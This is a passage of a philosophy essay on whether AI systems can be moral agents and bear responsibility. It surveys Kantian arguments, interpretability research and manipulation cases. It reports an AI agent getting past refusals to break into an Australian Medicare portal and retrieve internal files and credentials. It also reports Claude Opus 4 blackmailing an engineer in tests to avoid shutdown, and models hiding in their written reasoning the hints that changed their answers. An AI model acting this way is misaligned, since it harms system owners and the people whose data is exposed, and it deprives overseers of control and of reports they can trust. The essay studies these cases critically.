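Benossi and Bernecker ask whether we may stop robots from becoming moral agents. It would be wrong to do this to a child, because it would fail to respect her rational nature. They think we may do it to robots, which in their view lack even what the Kant scholar Allen Wood calls the "infrastructure of rationality", the preferences and power to start actions that animals share with us. They also welcome the result that robots aren't moral persons, because otherwise we couldn't make them sacrifice themselves to save human lives. This makes the result convenient, but it isn't evidence that the result is true.

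### Machines among rational beings

Kant's moral law applies to rational beings of any species, and Whyman, in *Could an AI follow the moral law?*, thinks this means AI could be a moral agent. Kant suggests that animal desires only obscure our knowledge of morality, so a machine without a body or senses might even be a better moral agent than we are.

Whyman regards this as a reason to doubt Kant. He prefers the view of the English philosopher Mary Midgley, who argued in *Beast and Man* (1979) that human reason evolved to serve the purposes of a particular animal. On her view, any intelligence must also be an organism. Her account of how human reason arose is plausible, but it doesn't rule out other origins for reason, just as the evolution of wings in animals didn't rule out building them for aeroplanes.

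In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, John Hooker (2018) makes the most detailed case for including machines. He takes up Kant's remark that the world of understanding is only a standpoint, and argues that we need no hidden causes to recognise an agent. He counts behaviour as action if we can explain it both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has only physical causes, but if you hold your breath to stop the hiccups, you also have a reason, because someone told you that it works.

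Hooker imagines a household robot that hasn't washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, it explains that its joints are starting to rust and its mechanic has told it to stay away from water. If the owner can routinely make sense of its behaviour in this way, she can reasonably regard it as an agent, even if she knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. Hooker is less sure that she must regard it as one. He thinks that if she chooses to deal with it as an agent, consistency commits her to respecting its autonomy, so she can't throw it away when she wants a newer model.

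Hooker also argues that everything an agent truly *does* is ethical. Suppose someone lies because it is convenient. This fails Kant's test in the same way as keeping the dead man's deposit, because if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies. Her reasons are therefore incoherent, and Hooker concludes that they can't explain what she did, so her lie is mere behaviour, like the hiccup. On this view, a machine that always acted on coherent reasons would be ethical.

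This conclusion is true because of how Hooker defines autonomy, so it doesn't tell us that a very capable machine will be autonomous. If the household robot starts smashing furniture, Hooker can only say that it isn't exercising its autonomy at that moment, and that its owner may stop it. Strangely, his definition also implies that a successful swindler isn't exercising his autonomy. Yet the swindler seems to have acted for reasons that we understand very well, which is why we blame him. Kant avoids this problem by saying that the moral law binds a free will even when that will breaks it.

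Hooker accepts that agents may not be responsible for what they do, since physical and social causes determine it. He would give up the idea of responsibility and ask which incentives work best, for example whether manufacturers who have taken every precaution should still pay for harm that their machines do. So a machine could be an agent in his sense, and have duties, even if we could not hold it responsible.

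### Reasoning well without a moral will

Kant warns against inferring a moral will from the ability to reason. In the *Religion*, he distinguishes three predispositions in human nature. Animality covers drives such as self-preservation, which need no reason. Humanity uses reason, but only to serve other incentives, as when we compare ourselves with others to judge how happy we are. Personality is the capacity to treat respect for the moral law as a sufficient motive in itself, and it is what makes us accountable.

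Kant adds in a note (6:26) that, as far as we can see, a being's having reason doesn't imply that its reason can move its will unconditionally, just by the thought that a maxim is fit to be a law for everyone. A machine might therefore plan a hospital's budget, explain the categorical imperative and give excellent moral advice, while its reason only served goals that came from elsewhere. It would then have something like humanity in this sense, but not personality. So a machine's success at harder problems wouldn't show that it was a moral agent.

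Some of Kant's readers think the note is a mistake. *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'* (2013) considers an argument, taken from Wood, that defines humanity as the power to set ends. To set and rank ends, a being must compare their value, and Kant thinks that all standards of value rest on morality. So any being that can set ends must also be able to respond to the moral law. The paper replies that in the *Religion*, "humanity" means only skill in finding means to ends that our desires supply. A being with only this skill wouldn't set any ends. The paper adds that it is logically possible that we are such beings, though it would be irrational for us to believe so.

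On either reading, it matters a great deal whether a machine sets ends or only finds means to them. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the end goals of AI agents. But even if an agent abandoned a task because the task was wrong, we could describe it either as setting itself an end or as serving a more general goal that it acquired in training.

### Following the law without being bound by it

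In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) accepts that AI systems aren't moral agents in Kant's sense but argues that they can still follow his principles. A small child who is not yet a full moral agent may tell the truth because her parents have forbidden her to lie, without understanding why lying is wrong. Sanwoolu proposes that we treat AI as "morally constrained" rather than morally accountable.

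The constraint would be Kant's formula of universal law, his test for maxims. Sanwoolu chooses it because Kant's other formulas refer more directly to humanity, autonomy or the will. Schönecker agrees that a machine could probably run such a test, but denies that the machine would be acting morally. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) translates the formula into a formal logic that evaluates an action together with its purpose, so the same action can be treated differently when its purpose differs.

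The test is reliable only if we give it the right maxim. Suppose you promised Toby $5,000 because he threatened you. A maxim of breaking promises fails the test, but Sanwoolu thinks a maxim of breaking forced promises passes. People need practical judgement to see which facts belong in the maxim. Sanwoolu thinks language models have a functional equivalent of this judgement in attention, the mechanism by which they weigh the parts of a text against one another.

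To illustrate this, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini about Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first described Harry's maxim as using an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy, and concluded that he had acted unethically. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, Gemini suggested that Harry used the oven because he couldn't afford a better one, and called this case "trickier", treating his poverty as possibly relevant. But its main objection to the first maxim was the environmental harm that would result if everyone acted on it. That is closer to an argument from consequences than to showing a contradiction in Harry's will.

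With Harry, we can ask which maxim he really acted on. If a machine has no will, that question may have no answer when we test the machine's own actions, and its designers could only choose between several descriptions of them. Sanwoolu's proposal could still be useful, because a machine that checked its plans in this way might behave better. But it would be following only the letter of the moral law, and Kant says that a person who does this may behave exactly like one who obeys the spirit.

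### What could count as evidence

If two people can behave identically and differ in this way, we can't infer a person's motives from her conduct. Transcendental freedom is even harder to detect, since no test could show whether a computer had it. So when Schönecker says that computers aren't free, he claims more than anyone could know on Kant's theory. Without observable signs to rely on, a Kantian can't tell whether the agent that switched off the heating is a moral agent.

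One might appeal to what Kant calls the fact of reason, the consciousness of the moral law that each of us has in our own case. But if a machine had this consciousness, only the machine would be directly aware of it. It could tell us, but a machine without this consciousness could have learned to say the same thing from human writing.

She might instead presume that only humans are free. Most of us do this in practice, but Kant doesn't think species matters. Hooker also points out that people have refused to recognise humans of other races and religions as moral agents, even when their behaviour plainly had reasons behind it.

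That leaves observable signs, such as Frierson's markers of freedom. For a machine, these might include the ability to apply a principle to an unfamiliar case and to put that principle ahead of its other goals. Such signs come in degrees and prove nothing about transcendental freedom, but a Kantian already relies on similar ones when she decides that a ten-year-old is responsible and a toddler isn't. If a machine showed the same signs as the ten-year-old, she couldn't dismiss them just because they had physical causes, since the child's behaviour has physical causes too. She would have a better reason for doubt if the machine were only reproducing the way people write about their principles, which experiments can at least partly test.

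## Evidence of control and intention in present AI systems

A language model's own account of its plans and motives is poor evidence that it has any, so researchers look inside the network, or change one thing in the model's situation and see what else changes. Few of them set out to study responsibility, but their results bear on how responsive these models are to reasons. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released more capable ones.

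### Planning

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, which it could in principle do without aiming at anything. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhymes. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had broken the network's activity down into patterns that stand for recognisable concepts, and they found the patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" already active before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model was planning the rhyme in advance rather than looking for one when it reached the last word.

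They then interfered with those patterns. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it ended the line with "green", although that doesn't rhyme. They replaced the planned word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the new word in about 70% of cases. It also changed the earlier part of the line to lead up to the new ending.

This comes close to List's test for causal control, since the researchers removed the aim and the behaviour changed. We rarely have such direct evidence about people, because nobody can switch off their intentions. But the aim was very small, only to produce a rhyme a few words later. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the cases they describe may not be typical.

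Other models don't always plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan, Watts and colleagues, August 2025) reports that Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised on the same poetry task. On short programming problems it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, and it could switch between the two from one word to the next. A well-made result therefore doesn't show that the model planned it. To find out whether the agent that switched off the heating had burst pipes in mind, we have to examine that command rather than rely on a general finding about language models.

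A system that can hold an aim and choose steps that serve it can turn a consideration into a course of action, which is part of what reactivity requires. But a burglar may plan as well as a locksmith, so we can't infer from a system's planning which reasons it can recognise.

### Reports of internal states

People don't need to be good at introspection to have guidance control, and many aren't good at it. But Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism behind an action to be the person's own, and Keshet requires responsible agents to attribute their actions to themselves. A system with some access to its own states would meet both conditions more easily.

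Such access is hard to test for, since a model's report may sound right only because it imitates how people write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Lindsey recorded the network activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it while the model was working on something else. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about, and checked the answer against the concept he had added. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable settings. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to notice an injected thought. In the successful trials, it reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it can't have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

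Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intention. He showed the model a sentence about a crooked picture, asked for the first word that came to mind, and wrote the answer "bread" in the model's place. When he asked whether the model had meant to say this, it usually called the word an accident. In other trials he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the network's earlier activity. The model then tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it.

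Telemachus could distinguish what he had meant to do from what he had merely done, and the model could do this in a limited way by comparing its output with its earlier states. But the experimenter could also alter those states to create a false intention, and the model then defended an answer it hadn't given. This is less damaging than it looks, because people make similar mistakes. Psychologists have handed people a photograph of a face they didn't choose and heard them explain why they had chosen it. The model's 20% detection rate is a bigger problem, because reports that miss four in five events aren't much use, even if they never include an event that didn't happen.

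Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, later repeated the injection experiment with large open-source models. They found that the models had some direct access to the fact that something unusual had happened, but couldn't reliably identify what it was and often guessed common words such as "apple". Researchers can also train models for this skill. Anthropic lists work from December 2025 on "activation oracles", language models that learn to answer questions in ordinary language about their own activations. Engineers may learn a good deal about a model from these answers, but it's less clear that the training gives the model the ordinary awareness of its aims that a person has while acting.

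For responsibility, it matters more whether a model can report what influenced its choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated preferences. A model might have learned, for example, to give natural light a lot of weight and quiet rather little. The training consisted only of choices, and nobody told the models the preferences. When asked, the models could report with some accuracy the weight they gave each attribute. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other decisions. So a model can sometimes explain its choices correctly, even when the explanation couldn't have appeared in its training text.

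### Stated reasons

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this reasoning produces the answer, we can read it to learn the reasons on which the model acted. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (May 2025). They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, Claude mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models gave some other argument for the answer.

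Arcuschin, Janiak, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, in a separate conversation, whether the second was bigger than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and argued plausibly for each answer. This happened 13% of the time with GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. The better models were much more consistent on this test, though the same Claude model did badly with the hints.

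Researchers can sometimes see how a model actually reaches its answer. In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition using a different method from the one it used to add.

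METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a more favourable account in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025). It used hints that a model couldn't exploit without working something out, and found that the models almost always did this work in their written reasoning. In the same way, someone who needs paper to multiply two long numbers leaves a record of how they did it, while someone who adds 6 and 7 in their head can give any explanation they like. So an agent's written plan is probably better evidence in a long task than in a single quick decision.

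A model that explains its actions unfaithfully may still be able to respond to reasons. Guidance control depends on the mechanism that produces an action, not on what the agent says about it. For example, a manager who unwittingly favours tall applicants still chooses whom to hire. The hints changed the models' answers, so the models were responding to something. It is still worrying that a professor's opinion often led them to a wrong answer, and that they didn't treat it as a reason they could state and defend. So to find out what an AI agent intended, we have to change the supposed reason and see whether the action changes.

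### Moral judgement and irrelevant wording

The same test applies to moral judgement. If a model recognises moral reasons, its verdict should change when the morally important facts change and stay the same when only the wording changes.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), whose study Keshet cites against the idea that models reason morally as people do, found that many of the models' verdicts changed with the wording of the question. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they gave dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared the answers with those of people in the United States. In the first study, with 22 dilemmas and 285 people, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In the second, with 474 people, the researchers reversed the wording so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to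 the other. Unlike people, most of the models leaned towards "no" in both versions. Such a model might say "no" when asked whether you should report a colleague, and also when asked whether you should keep quiet about him.

A third study, with 491 people and everyday problems from Reddit, showed the same pattern. The researchers then compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases. That gives some reason to doubt that this training makes models more responsive to moral reasons.

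Wording affects human judgement too, so a few failures of this kind can't rule out receptivity. But a bias towards one word is hard to reconcile with the understandable pattern of recognition that Fischer and Ravizza require.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues (2025) asked six leading models to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, reach a verdict and say what further information they needed. The models generally did better than people without training in ethics on the short stories that researchers typically use, which contain little except the morally relevant facts. But when Kilov and colleagues hid those facts among irrelevant details in new cases, several of the models did significantly worse than people without training in ethics.

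The result matters for agents because the moral problems they meet at work aren't written out for them as short stories. The heating agent would have had a bill, a list of rooms and perhaps a weather forecast, and would have had to notice for itself that together they raised a dilemma about frost and a neighbour's ceiling.

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) proposes judging models by their behaviour, using ten criteria that include context sensitivity and "normative integrity" (fidelity to a set of values). He illustrates them with imagined situations facing a driverless city bus and thinks that ChatGPT-4o already handles these impressively. He warns that demanding rigid consistency would penalise a model for responding to a difference between two cases. This is right, but it doesn't justify the inconsistency of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested, since the two versions of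 their questions differed only in how they asked for the verdict. Brophy assumes that such models aren't moral agents and asks only whether they behave reliably enough to use. His criteria could still provide evidence for someone who takes the graded account and leaves open whether the models are moral agents.

### From advice to conduct

Judging a case well and acting well are different abilities. In *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether improving one would improve the other. They began with fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so on this test.

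Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training a model on well-behaved answers to situations similar to a blackmail test reduced its rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. When the answers also included the ethical deliberation behind them, the rate fell to 3%. The researchers then tried material much less like the test, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like the test improved the model's score on that test but not its conduct in separate audits.

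These results are the best evidence so far that a moral reason learned in one role can affect what a model does in another. If a model had only learned to avoid blackmail in stories about engineers, teaching it to advise a worried accountant should have made no difference. The comparison between answers with and without deliberation also suggests that the reasons contributed to the effect. A sceptic could say that the training merely made the model more likely to write like a conscientious person, who wouldn't blackmail anyone, but we don't usually think less of a person's honesty because it comes from a general disposition. To find out whether the model also recognises reasons, researchers would need to vary them, for example by making a threat the only way to save someone's life.

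In December 2026, however, Lindsey reported in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment is compatible with the success in May, since one method may work where many others fail, but it suggests that present models' sensitivity to moral reasons is patchy. Todd and Tognazzini's Tony, who understands everyone's pain except yours, is unusual for a person, but gaps like his may be normal in models. If so, we have to ask whether a model could have recognised the reason that applied on a given occasion, rather than how responsive it is overall.

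### Whether any of this amounts to agency

Philosophers disagree about whether the same AI systems are agents at all. The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some already have a kind of free will, according to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* He calls it functional free will and adopts List's three conditions for it. Functional free will doesn't imply consciousness or require intentions to alter the physical chain of causes.

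Martela considers Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an assassin drone he made up. Voyager sets itself tasks, breaks them into steps and revises its methods when they fail. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain such behaviour is to suppose that the system has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He adds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

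The drone is imaginary, so it can illustrate the argument but can't support it. Voyager is a real system, but its developers gave it the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible, and it sets its own goals only as means to that end. Martela could still be right, because an employee who didn't choose her firm's aims still acts intentionally, but his claim is more modest than the phrase "free will" suggests.

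Keshet accepts that treating a model as if it had beliefs can be useful, but denies that this makes the beliefs real. A thermometer that reads 22°C gives information about the room only because people interpret it. A wrong reading is a malfunction, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken. Keshet calls the thermometer's kind of meaning derived and the person's intrinsic, and thinks that language models have only the derived kind. He denies that a random draw makes a model an author. He also denies that models which compare several chains of reasoning really choose among them, because they select the most frequent or highest-scoring answer without endorsing it.

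Keshet is right that sampling isn't choosing, but choosing might happen elsewhere. In the poetry experiment, the network represented "rabbit" before the software sampled any word of the second line, and that representation guided the words that followed. He also describes training as predicting the next word in human texts, with no sampling from the model's own output. That leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers.

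Keshet says that his view is compatible with Fischer and Ravizza's, and that models fail even their test because statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern what they do. This contrast needs more support, because whether a statistical system responds to reasons depends on what happens when the reasons change, which Keshet doesn't test. He gives the example of a model that asserts in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justifies breaking them in another. Experimenters can count such inconsistencies. They could also test his claim that the model has no capacity to reconcile the two answers by showing it both and checking whether it revises one, and whether its later conduct follows the revision.

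Formosa and colleagues set a different standard, by which even a bacterium is an agent because it constantly adjusts its behaviour to keep itself alive. A language model, they argue, learned from fixed data and can't change itself in response to what happens. This describes a chatbot answering single questions better than it describes an AI agent, which reads the result of each step and tries something else if the last one failed. Its weights usually stay the same, but it does adapt within the task. It also isn't obvious that an agent has to be trying to survive, since we don't doubt the agency of a hunger striker.

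They have a stronger case about what they call full autonomy, which requires generating and ranking one's own goals, having a range of worthwhile options, and reflecting critically on one's values. In their example, a model can produce the sentence "I respect myself" without being able to value itself. They don't think this limit is permanent for machines, and they allow that a future system might have a limited kind of moral agency without consciousness.

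Some of these disagreements are about facts, and experiments could settle them. Researchers can test Martela's claim that a description in terms of goals predicts an agent's behaviour in new situations better than a simpler one. They can compare what a model endorses in one conversation with what it does in another, weeks later and in a different role. They can also test whether an agent ever revises a general aim because of an argument, and whether the revision lasts, which would bear on what Formosa and colleagues say about reflection. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" already bears on Keshet's statement that nothing indicates self-attribution in these models, since Claude disowned an answer that didn't match its earlier states.

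No such experiment would settle whether a model's states mean anything *to the model*. Keshet could accept every result described here and still say that the states have only derived meaning, since he doesn't think functional organisation is enough for them to have meaning of their own. Someone who thinks that meaning consists in having the right causes and effects would draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. The dispute is also partly about the word "agent". Chai and Railton place even a sponge larva on their scales, so for them the useful question is how much of each capacity a system has.

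### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes this as the first known case of its kind. A person can be held responsible for a break-in, so the case lets us see how far Williams's four elements apply when no person carried it out. Applying them to an AI agent is an inference from his work.

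IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account. The company was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Such tasks teach models to find and analyse public information. The model had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, reports that early on 19 June, Australian time, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way past the restrictions, retrieved internal files and statistics, and wrote files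 of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

*Cause* is the easiest element to establish, because the breach wouldn't have happened without the agent's actions. But it presumably also wouldn't have happened if OpenAI had kept the experimental model off the live internet, as it has since done. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the breach depended on each of these without any further change, so both would have a degree of responsibility of 1, which doesn't settle whether to blame the agent or OpenAI.

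The agent's *intention* is harder to establish. Its entry was not an accident, unlike Telemachus's leaving the door ajar. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent met blocks telling it "no" and found a way round them, and that his deputy, Richard Marles, spoke of it scaling the fence. OpenAI says the agent was trying throughout to find the figure it had been asked for. If so, entering the portal was a means and the figure was the end. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the agent intended to get the figure if it would have had no reason to break in had it been able to get the figure without doing so.

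That is a plausible reading of what the agent did, but it comes from the company that made the agent, and the company's account has changed in one respect. In its first email to the Australian government, in September, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any credentials, the passwords and keys that open a system. In a later statement, it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI's claim that it "did not intend" the activity describes its own intention, not the agent's.

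We also don't know whether the agent recognised the refusals as a reason to stop. A person who comes to a locked gate usually understands that somebody wants to keep her out, but a system searching for a number might treat a refused request only as a method that didn't work, like a broken link. OpenAI could investigate this by running the task again in two closed copies of the site. In one, a notice would mark the remaining files as private. In the other, the same files would be open to everyone but the first link would be faulty. If the agent forced its way in just as readily in both, it wasn't receptive to privacy as a reason to stop, however skilfully it pursued the figure. If the notice stopped it, we would have evidence that it can respond to such a reason and that the refusals in June hadn't conveyed it.

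Williams's third element, *state of mind*, has no obvious counterpart in this case. Agamemnon could say that the gods had clouded his wits, because people knew what he was normally like. The closest parallel is that the model lacked the usual safeguards. If those are filters around a model, removing them didn't change its state. If they consist of further training, the public versions may behave differently because they have learned different dispositions, and the experimental model was in its own normal state. Either way, the lack of safeguards doesn't resemble a passing frenzy that would excuse the agent. It is more relevant to whether OpenAI took enough care.

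The *response* came entirely from people and institutions. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of it. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October. The company also promised money for Australian cyber defences and paused training involving tool use for its most capable models. It could retrain or withdraw the agent, but engineers also repair or replace faulty thermostats, and whether it makes sense to blame a machine is a separate question.

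Nobody was prosecuted. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct by an AI system. The offence would resemble the employer liability that Williams mentions. A court could convict a company of it by examining the company's precautions, without deciding whether its agent had intended anything.

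## Whether being designed by others excludes responsibility

Suppose experiments showed that the agent that broke into the Medicare portal understood the refusals and meant to get round them. Someone could still object that the break-in was really OpenAI's doing, because OpenAI made the agent and trained it to pursue such tasks. On this view, a system whose makers chose its aims isn't responsible for its acts, however much control it has now. This objection differs from the argument that physics determines what a computer does, because physics may determine what we do too.

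### The thinking automaton

Kant discussed a version of this objection to human freedom in 1788. If God created us, everything we do seems to have its first cause in someone else's decision. Kant says that if people were, in themselves, only parts of a series of events in time, each would be a marionette or an automaton that a supreme craftsman had built and wound up. He compares the automaton to those of Jacques de Vaucanson, a French inventor who exhibited a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck in the 1730s.

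Kant describes an automaton that thinks, is conscious of itself, and seems to itself to act spontaneously. He says it would be deluded if it mistook this for freedom because, although many of the causes of its movements are inside it, "the last and highest is found in a foreign hand". So a machine could meet Jo's condition, by ascribing its desires and decisions to itself, and still not be free in Kant's sense.

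Kant thinks being created by God doesn't take away people's freedom, because creation concerns things in themselves, which are outside time. God causes people to exist but doesn't cause their actions in the world we observe. Kant takes a similar view of people who turn out wicked despite an education that did others good. We may think of them as born villains, but we still blame them, and they accept the blame. Kant says this makes sense only if their conduct comes from a free cause.

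In Kant's theory, having a maker adds nothing to the problem of determinism. He says that even a being that owed its existence to nobody would be unfree if earlier events determined its actions. A Kantian might still deny that machines can escape determinism as humans do, because engineers work at particular times on things we can observe. But the same is true of parents and teachers, and Kant doesn't think their influence makes them responsible for a child's wrongs.

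### Values that an agent cannot get rid of

The philosopher Alfred Mele argued in 1995 that whether someone is autonomous depends partly on how she acquired her values. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it twelve hours a day. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that she values many things more than philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she thinks about it. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

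Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply this idea to robots. They observe that critics usually name some ability that robots lack, and that engineers then promise to build it. To avoid this exchange, they grant that engineers might one day build a robot with every ability a moral agent needs, including consciousness and the power to reflect on its values. They argue that it might still not be responsible:

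1. Only an agent that is autonomous to some degree is morally responsible.
2. A value isn't authentically an agent's own if the agent can't get rid of it or greatly weaken it, and didn't arrange this itself. Mele calls such a value compelled.
3. A robot needs some objective before it will do anything, even learn. Its makers supply the objective, and the robot can't get rid of it.
4. So the robot isn't responsible for actions that are rooted in that objective.

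In another of Mele's examples, a devil creates an agent with certain values already fixed in her. The devil overrides no earlier values, but Mele still counts the agent's values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä use this example to answer a possible objection, that the brainwashers wronged Beth by overriding values she already had, whereas a new robot has none to override.

Hakli and Mäkelä accept that genes and upbringing may determine what people are like, but they think it matters how this happens. They imagine a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years he begins to question what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we could even imagine a robot changing in this way, though we can easily imagine a man doing so.

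But the son probably didn't give up everything. He needed some concern, such as a horror of suffering, to reject the rest, and he may never have chosen that concern or been able to lose it. Under Mele's definition, a value can be compelled even if no agent installed it, so the aims that evolution gave us can be compelled. Most parents couldn't stop caring about their children if they tried. If compelled aims rule out responsibility, a father who robs a pharmacy to get medicine for his daughter isn't responsible for the robbery. If he is responsible, because he could have found another way to help her, then a robot with a fixed objective might be responsible for how it pursues that objective.

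The argument's third premise also fits some machines better than others. Hakli and Mäkelä's example of an installed value is a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour while it learns. With a language model, separate software does the scoring during training, and the finished model usually runs without it. Training leaves the model with dispositions that may not match what the formula rewarded. Researchers could test whether a model can get rid of any of these dispositions by reflection. But since a model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, any such change might last no longer than the task.

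### Four cases

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom uses four cases of manipulation to argue that nobody is responsible if earlier causes determine everything. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes the cases. In each, Professor Plum reasons selfishly and decides to kill White.

- *Case 1.* Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to lead to the murder.
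- *Case 2.* His manipulators programmed him in advance to behave in this way.
- *Case 3.* He grew up in a selfish society that taught him to reason like this.
- *Case 4.* Plum reasons in the same way in an ordinary deterministic world, without any manipulators.

Pereboom's first premise is that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, even though he responds to reasons and approves of his own motives. His second premise is that no case differs from the next in any way that affects responsibility. It follows that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

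A designed machine most resembles Plum in Case 2. But Pereboom's argument can't excuse only machines, because if it works, it excuses everyone, as Pereboom accepts. According to the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he thinks the one theory that might give us the control we need conflicts with our best physics. He concludes that we don't have free will of this kind, and that we could live well without believing in it.

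To excuse machines but not people, we need a relevant difference between Case 2 and the last two cases. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that Plum isn't exercising intentional agency when someone directly manipulates him. This might excuse a robot under remote control, but it is harder to apply to one that works without further intervention from its makers. Other philosophers say that a manipulator bypasses the victim's ability to reason and choose. That applies to Beth but not to Ernie in Mele's example. The goddess Diana creates a fertilised egg, knowing that it will grow into Ernie and that he will perform a particular action thirty years later. Ernie has no abilities for her to bypass when she creates the egg.

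Like Ernie, a machine has no earlier self, but nobody who trains a language model can foresee its actions as Diana foresees his. De Marco and Cyr also discuss Natalie, a gentle woman whose values change overnight because of an electromagnetic storm. She wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. If we excuse Natalie, it can't be because somebody else planned the murder. Perhaps we excuse both her and Beth because they suddenly lost their own values. That excuse wouldn't apply to a new machine, which had no earlier values to lose.

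Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. He begins with Case 4, where an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible, and works back to Case 1. If no case differs relevantly from the next, she should be undecided about Case 1 too. McKenna adds that some religious converts and new parents report having changed deeply in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, yet we still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards.

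McKenna also suggested that victims of manipulation may be fully responsible for their actions but not for the characters they act from. The same seems reasonable for a machine that met the other conditions of moral agency. If it broke into a website, it might be responsible for the break-in but not for being disposed to do such things.

### Design as covert manipulation

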